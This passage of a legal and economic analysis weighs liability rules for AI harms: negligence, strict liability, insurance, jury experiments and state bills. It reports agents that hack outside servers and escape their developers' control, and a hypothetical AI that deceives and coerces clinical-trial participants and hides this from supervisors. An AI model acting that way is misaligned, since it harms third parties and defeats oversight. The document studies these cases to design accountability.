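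Yao's treatment of drift is less convincing. The frolic rule releases the employer because the employee is personally liable. Yao releases the user and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design, but releasing an employer doesn't make the employee's teachers liable. The victim must then rely on product law alone, which requires a defect and a covered kind of damage. Yao also comes close to treating every drift as proof of a defect, which would make the developer an insurer.

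The approach also needs a complete log. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that after *Amazon v. Perplexity* the records of an agent's conduct may be spread across the user's device, the user's account and the provider's systems. Yao would let courts hold a missing log against the company responsible for keeping it, which gives developers a reason to keep one. This rule does not help much when an outsider runs downloaded weights and records nothing.

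### "Operational agency"

*Operational Agency* deals with the same problem by examining how the system behaved. In its example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI deploys further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and the user's request was too general to show intent or knowledge. To reach the people behind the software, courts would look at three characteristics of the system. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its capacity for prediction for foresight, and its safety design would show the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect these findings to the choices of developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, without making the system a legal person.

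Two of the three substitutes work reasonably well for the break-in. The agent's safety design is good evidence of how careful the developer was, and a record showing that the system had identified the server as protected would undermine a claim that no safeguard could have been triggered. The substitute for intent is riskier because, even if the log shows a determined effort to get past the login page, no one at the company had that intent. Attributing it to the developer would treat an accident as something close to hacking.

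The framework draws partly on the innocent-agent doctrine, under which someone who uses an unknowing person, such as a child, to commit a crime is guilty of it. The doctrine covers the employee who orders the break-in but not a developer that never wanted one. The framework is therefore more useful for dividing blame between careless companies than for applying the hacking statutes.

Both proposals require courts to reconstruct what the system did. Yao's is easier to use, because courts would check whether the system had specific features, such as a confirmation step or a log. Experts could take months to draw a causal graph of a large team of agents, and each side would draw its own.

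### The suit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026 the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their central allegation is that the companies knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

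The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Private claimants can seek an order to stop a practice or return money, but not damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups object to deploying systems that hack third parties, escape their developers' control or pose catastrophic risks, and to building superintelligence and AI that improves itself. They argue that all this is a public nuisance.

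This approach avoids most of the questions about agents, because the groups do not need to show that a developer is a publisher, a manufacturer or the agent's principal. They must still have lost money or property themselves. The groups allege that the companies' technology forced them to divert resources from planned work, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in a medical association's suit against the insurer Aetna in 2023.

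The complaint emphasises that the models acted without human intervention. That supports the claim that they are dangerous, but it weakens any argument that the intrusions violated hacking statutes that require intent. Public nuisance is the better theory, because it concerns unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property. A judge who accepted it would probably still prefer an order narrower than a ban on new models, such as requiring companies to isolate their tests and report escapes, because a ban would involve economic and security questions that judges usually leave to legislators.

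Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Reuters reporting. No court appears to have ruled on the complaint by early December. In a separate case, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would resume only with additional safeguards.

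### Officials in Europe and India

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, adds that legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes testing before a model's release. Even if the Act applies, it does not give a hacked company a claim for compensation, so the owner of a European server would have to rely on national law.

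Indian officials are discussing agents as part of the planned AI law, but none appears to have said who should be liable for them. Existing law gives the server's owner a fairly good claim. Section 43 of the Information Technology Act requires anyone who accesses a computer or copies its data without the owner's permission to pay compensation. Unlike the American statute, it does not require intent, which matters only when the state prosecutes. The owner would still have to show that the developer, the deployer or the business was the person who gained access. The Act attributes a message from an automated system to whoever programmed the system or had it programmed, which gives the owner an argument against the developer.

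## How each label changes the incentive to invest in safety

The rule that decides who pays for the agent's break-in also affects how much companies spend on preventing the next one. Economists who study accident law judge liability rules largely by this effect. In their account, a developer compares the cost of a safeguard with the damages it expects to pay without it, so the label affects its choices before anyone is hurt. The theory makes clear predictions, but AI companies depart from its assumptions in several ways.

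### Care and scale

Analysis of safety incentives usually starts with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking precautions (B), the probability that the barge would break away (P) and the size of the loss if it did (L). Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which B is less than P × L. A $50,000 test that removes a 1% chance of a $10m injury is worth buying, because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm.

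The amount of harm also depends on the level of activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of driving, where care is how cautiously a person drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. A developer that halves its chatbot's rate of dangerous replies but doubles its number of users has not reduced the total harm.

In negligence cases, courts mostly examine how careful a company was. A court will consider whether a companion chatbot had reasonable safeguards, but seldom whether the company should have offered it to so many lonely people. Strict liability affects decisions about both safeguards and the number of users, because a company that pays for every injury pays more as its service grows, however careful it is.

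### One safeguard under four rules

Suppose a chatbot service causes $20m of expected harm a year, and a safeguard that costs $6m a year would cut this to $8m. The safeguard prevents $12m of harm for $6m, so it passes Hand's test. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the $12m it would otherwise have to pay.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the safeguard | Developer's yearly cost with it | Does it buy? | Harm left with victims |
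|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | $0 | $6m | No | $20m |
| Liability after notice, if 30% of harm follows a notice | $6m | $8.4m | No | $14m |
| Negligence | $20m | $6m | Yes | $8m |
| Strict liability | $20m | $14m | Yes | $0 |

Under immunity the developer saves nothing by buying the safeguard. Under negligence it buys the safeguard to escape $20m of liability, and the victims bear the remaining $8m because the developer has taken reasonable care. (Strictly, a careless developer should owe only the $12m that the safeguard would have prevented, because claimants must show that the carelessness caused their harm. It still saves money by buying.)

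Under strict liability the developer buys the $6m safeguard and also pays for the $8m of harm that still occurs. If the service earns $10m a year before these costs, the developer makes $4m under negligence but loses $4m under strict liability, so it would have to raise prices, shrink the service or close it. Closing is the right result if the service is worth only $10m in total, but not if free users gain a further $15m from it.

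Under liability after notice, which Volokh proposes for defamation, a $6m safeguard would cut the developer's exposure from $6m to $2.4m. That saves only $3.6m, so the developer does not buy it. The safeguard would pay for itself only if more than half the harm followed a notice. The developer does have good reason to buy a $1m complaints team that blocks reported falsehoods. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to correct falsehoods but little reason to prevent them, and they can also save money by making complaints difficult to send.

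Only the immunity row closely matches one of the labels, that of an American intermediary. A European or Indian intermediary is closer to the notice row. A publisher can be in the notice row or the negligence row, depending on whether the claimant is a public figure. An American manufacturer is usually in the negligence row for design claims. The European directive is closer to the last row for the kinds of damage it covers.

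Liability rules also differ in how they reward invention. Suppose an engineer thinks of an untested $1m method that might prevent a further $3m of harm. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to try it, but negligence gives it little reason, because a court will not call a company careless for lacking a method nobody uses. Weil (2024) relies on this argument for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because no one yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

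### Harm larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm, the expected harm is $100m. But a developer worth $1bn can lose at most $1bn, so its expected loss is $10m. It would not spend $30m to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100m of expected harm. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Switching from negligence to strict liability does not solve the problem, because the developer would go bankrupt under either rule.

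The largest developers are not judgment-proof for most accidents. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at roughly $20bn, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model is much more likely to be judgment-proof. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks other pressures distort the big companies' decisions more than the judgment-proof problem does. These include the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from safety research they did not pay for.

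Trout also points out that developers lose business after some accidents even without legal liability, because customers leave a product that injures them. That pressure is weakest when the victim was never a customer. The accountant, the woman in the deepfake and the server's owner cannot take their business elsewhere, so the choice of liability rule matters more for them than for a user who gets bad advice.

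### Developers and the businesses they supply

Sharkey's principle, that whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should be liable, is harder to apply when both a developer and a deployer can help prevent it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the economist Steven Shavell, exempting one of them from liability encourages that company to do too little to prevent harm. One objection is that liability for deployers alone might be enough, because deployers would pay developers more for a safer model.

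Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, tests that idea with an economic model of one developer and several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over fees. The businesses add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the model, accidents become rarer as safety data grows, but each extra example helps less.

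Tsoy finds that the competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may invest too little, because it recovers through fees only part of what its safety work is worth to those businesses. In the example above, the safeguard saves deployers $12m if they pay all the claims, but the developer will not buy it if it can recover less than half of that through higher fees.

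Making the developer liable gives similar results in Tsoy's model, since the parties can adjust their fees to account for the liability. A minimum safety standard does raise investment, though a strict one cuts profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The model describes an idealised market and leaves out catastrophes. It also counts only harm that costs the businesses something. If nobody makes the travel agency pay for an injured bystander, the agency has no reason to pay the developer to prevent the injury.

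### Blocking too much, testing too little and paying late

The figures so far exclude any harm done by the safeguard itself, as OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name did. If the $6m safeguard also blocked useful answers worth $10m to users who pay nothing for them, it would cost society $16m to prevent $12m of harm. The developer would still buy it, because the developer pays for the harm its answers cause but loses little by withholding useful ones.

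A second problem is that looking for dangers creates evidence. An internal test showing that a model encourages self-harm helps the developer fix the problem, but also helps a claimant prove that the developer foresaw the danger. Ramakrishnan, who otherwise defends negligence, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in this respect, because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to investigate models before harm occurs.

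As with defamation, a developer gains more from ignorance under a notice rule than under negligence. Under pure strict liability it gains nothing from ignorance, because it pays whether or not it knew, so a test can only save it money. Punitive damages usually require recklessness or worse, so they restore the incentive to stay ignorant even where ordinary liability is strict.

Delay also weakens the incentive. Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023 and lost nearly two years later, long after OpenAI had improved the version of ChatGPT at issue. Suppose a start-up whose investors expect a 15% annual return will pay its claims after five years. The $12m that the safeguard saves is then worth slightly less than $6m to the start-up today, so it does not buy the safeguard even under strict liability. Courts sometimes add interest, which reduces the effect. Weil replies that companies respond to the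 liability they expect, not to the judgment itself, and therefore wants legislatures to set the rules in advance instead of waiting for judges to develop them.

### When an insurer pays

Insurance can preserve or destroy the developer's incentive to buy the safeguard. If an insurer covers all the harm under strict liability and cannot tell whether the developer has the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way, so the developer saves nothing by buying it. Insurers call the loss of care that results from being insured "moral hazard". An insurer that can inspect the system might charge about $20m without the safeguard and $8m with it, which fully restores the incentive.

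*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers mostly cannot check which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the claimed controls exist. Because many businesses depend on the same few models, one failure could also produce thousands of claims at once.

Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, describes three standard clauses on generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only that last category, and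 the third excludes injuries from a company's products or completed work. An insurer could refuse claims like the accountant's and still cover a claim over a suicide, or refuse both.

In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use the clauses. Older policies that do not mention AI may cover it by default. An exclusion makes a business bear its own risk, which gives a solvent deployer more reason to be careful or to stop using AI. But if the deployer has no assets, its victims lose their best chance of compensation.

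The biggest developers are already largely uninsured. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover was capped at roughly $300m, and that Anthropic was paying its $1.5bn copyright settlement from its own funds. Specialist insurers offer cover with conditions. Beazley asks about a company's AI governance before insuring it, and Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Limits on such policies reach only $25m to $50m per customer.

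### How jurors divide the blame

The worked example also assumes that courts will assign the harm to the right party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what jurors might do with the blame they attach to the AI system itself. In the experiment, 199 Americans recruited online each judged two of four written cases: a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a harmful AI-written weight-loss plan, an author's manuscript that leaked through an AI tool, and an AI system that deleted business data.

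Participants first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and had them divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned one of several rules for converting fault into money, saw on a calculator what each party would pay, and could change their answers.

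Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants blamed the AI most often in the two cases where the researchers had described the company as contributing to the harm. They blamed it in 40% of judgments about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

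When the AI could no longer be blamed, its share of the blame often went to people who did not run it. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share moved to the victim, the user or both. That figure overstates the problem, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion also moves some blame to the victim. The victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would give in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

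One participant first assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, it would have had 55%. The participant then changed the split to 30% for the company, 45% for the user and 25% for the victim. For an injury worth $100,000, the company would owe $30,000 instead of $55,000 if each defendant pays only its own share. In the worked example, a developer that expects to pay for 55% of every injury would buy the $6m safeguard because it avoids $6.6m in liability, but a developer that expects to pay for 30% would not, because it would avoid only $3.6m.

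Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless companies and users, a rule California already applies to a victim's economic loss. In the manuscript example, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the company. But the rule would not address blame that shifts to the victim. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame shifted to the victim and none shifted to the user.

Participants who knew this rule rarely invented fault to reach a rich company, as critics might fear jurors would. Among those who learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, although a pooled analysis found a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in victims' favour. The evidence is limited because participants read short summaries alone, without lawyers, witnesses or deliberation. A real trial would also never ask jurors for the AI's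 share, so lawyers could steer them towards the company from the start.

### What companies changed after lawsuits

Some developers have added safeguards soon after families sued. Character Technologies announced new safety features when Megan Garcia's suit became public in October 2024, and a separate model for teenagers that December. A year after the suit, it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, and has since used software to estimate which users are minors.

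The timing fits the theory but does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. A feature released a month after a lawsuit was probably in development before the suit was filed. The companies were also under pressure from newspapers, parents and regulators. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots, and in October California enacted a law on them. Meta changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers in August 2025, after a Reuters investigation rather than a suicide suit. If companies respond only to bad publicity, lawsuits may matter mainly because they attract it, and changing the liability rule would make little difference.

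Companies may also want their rivals to accept the same limits. OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor on 28 August to support a bill on children's safety and companion chatbots. A developer that restricts teenagers on its own may lose them to a less careful competitor, whereas a statute restricts both. Internal documents from the coordinated suits in San Francisco could provide better evidence of why companies add safeguards, for instance if they show that a manager approved an age check because of the company's legal exposure. Even then, a new safeguard would not prove that fewer users were harmed.

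The law of evidence tries not to discourage safety improvements after an injury. In federal court, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. California has a similar rule, but it does not protect manufacturers in strict liability cases. The state's supreme court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass producer would not risk further injuries just to keep an improvement out of evidence. In a California state court, the product label could therefore let a family show the jury the parental controls that OpenAI added after their child died.

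### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer or disable the courts. Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter such events. The paper therefore proposes charging developers for that risk in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

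In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected harm of $2bn. Each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the developer and deployer would pay for the risk as well as the injuries.

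American courts would resist this for two reasons that Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which is hard to prove in most AI cases, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. The ratio here is 200 to 1, whereas the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but neither can relax a constitutional limit.

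The award is also extremely sensitive to the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. At 0.02%, the total is $200m, and at 2% it is $20bn. Weil answers that every method of governing AI depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how one system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can correct its estimate the following year more easily than a court can take back a $20bn judgment.

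Another difficulty is that a $2bn award matches the risk only if every deployment that carries the risk leads to such a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200m, and the court would have to multiply the award by ten. A start-up worth $1bn could not pay even the original sum. Weil concedes that the method works poorly if catastrophes are likely to happen without smaller failures first. Weil also accepted, in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that developers might learn to prevent the warning signs without reducing the underlying danger. The proposed correction, giving heavy weight to how closely each smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic one, adds another uncertain estimate.

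van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would give liability a supporting role until regulators can act. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, and worry that strict liability would hold back useful innovation. Weil responds that developers should pay for the risks they create and receive subsidies for the benefits, instead of an indirect subsidy in the form of unpaid damages. The argument assumes that governments would actually provide well-aimed subsidies. Weil also recognises that liability cannot reach some effects at all, as when one lab's published model lets a competitor catch up and a third lab rushes out something dangerous in response.

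### Compulsory insurance

Because a developer may be unable to pay a damages award, Weil would also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors set aside enough money. The insurer or investors would then have a reason to examine the risk before release, and the developer would have a cost it could reduce immediately, rather than a possible lawsuit years later.

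Trout prefers an insurance requirement that applies to a few leading developers and covers only catastrophes, since markets and existing insurance already deal fairly well with routine accidents. The ideal insurer would be a specialised mutual, owned by its customers. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because the risk would then stay inside the company. A mutual should monitor its members better, as each would pay for the others' carelessness, though competitors might be reluctant to show one another how their systems work.

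The insurance market's capacity limits either plan. Trout estimates the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, barely more than the average catastrophe in Weil's example. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and limits their liability above it. Weil rejects that model for AI because a cap on liability weakens deterrence just as a lack of assets does. With a $1bn cap, a developer that has a 1% chance of causing $10bn of harm again expects to lose only $10m, even if it could pay in full. Trout suggests the government could charge risk-based premiums for the disasters that commercial insurers will not cover, so that developers would still pay something for the risk above the cap.

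### Shields for developers that follow a standard

Some lawmakers would encourage good practice by offering developers a liability shield instead of increasing their liability. The effect depends on what a developer must do to qualify. If it has to install the $6m safeguard, it buys the safeguard and the victims bear the remaining $8m, as under negligence but with less uncertainty for everyone. If it only has to publish a document, the shield is close to immunity.

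The best-known example is Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would have covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or over $100m of computing. It would have freed them from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

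A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a report on its risk assessments. Accepting certain European safety requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing could count as compliance. But the developer would write its own protocol, so it would have a reason to make its commitments easy to meet.

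The threshold was also strange because a developer could be liable in negligence for 99 serious injuries but not for 100, the reverse of what Weil proposes. The shield would have removed liability for the largest harms, where a company's limited assets already weaken it most. None of the five test cases would have come near the threshold.

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (BillTrack50, 2026), and it had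 not passed by July.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies endorsed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). A $3m penalty would not by itself persuade a developer to buy a $6m safeguard. The audits may matter more, because a developer that must let an outsider check its compliance has less reason to avoid looking for problems.

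Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company sued by the state's attorney general can use as a defence that it discovered its own violation through testing. Private victims cannot sue under the law, so the defence would not protect a developer from a family's product claim. CSIS proposes that governments license independent bodies to verify safety practices, mainly so that insurers can price the risk. A liability shield based on such checks would be much better than one based on a developer's own protocol, provided the verifiers update their standard as models change and do not depend on the developers for their income.
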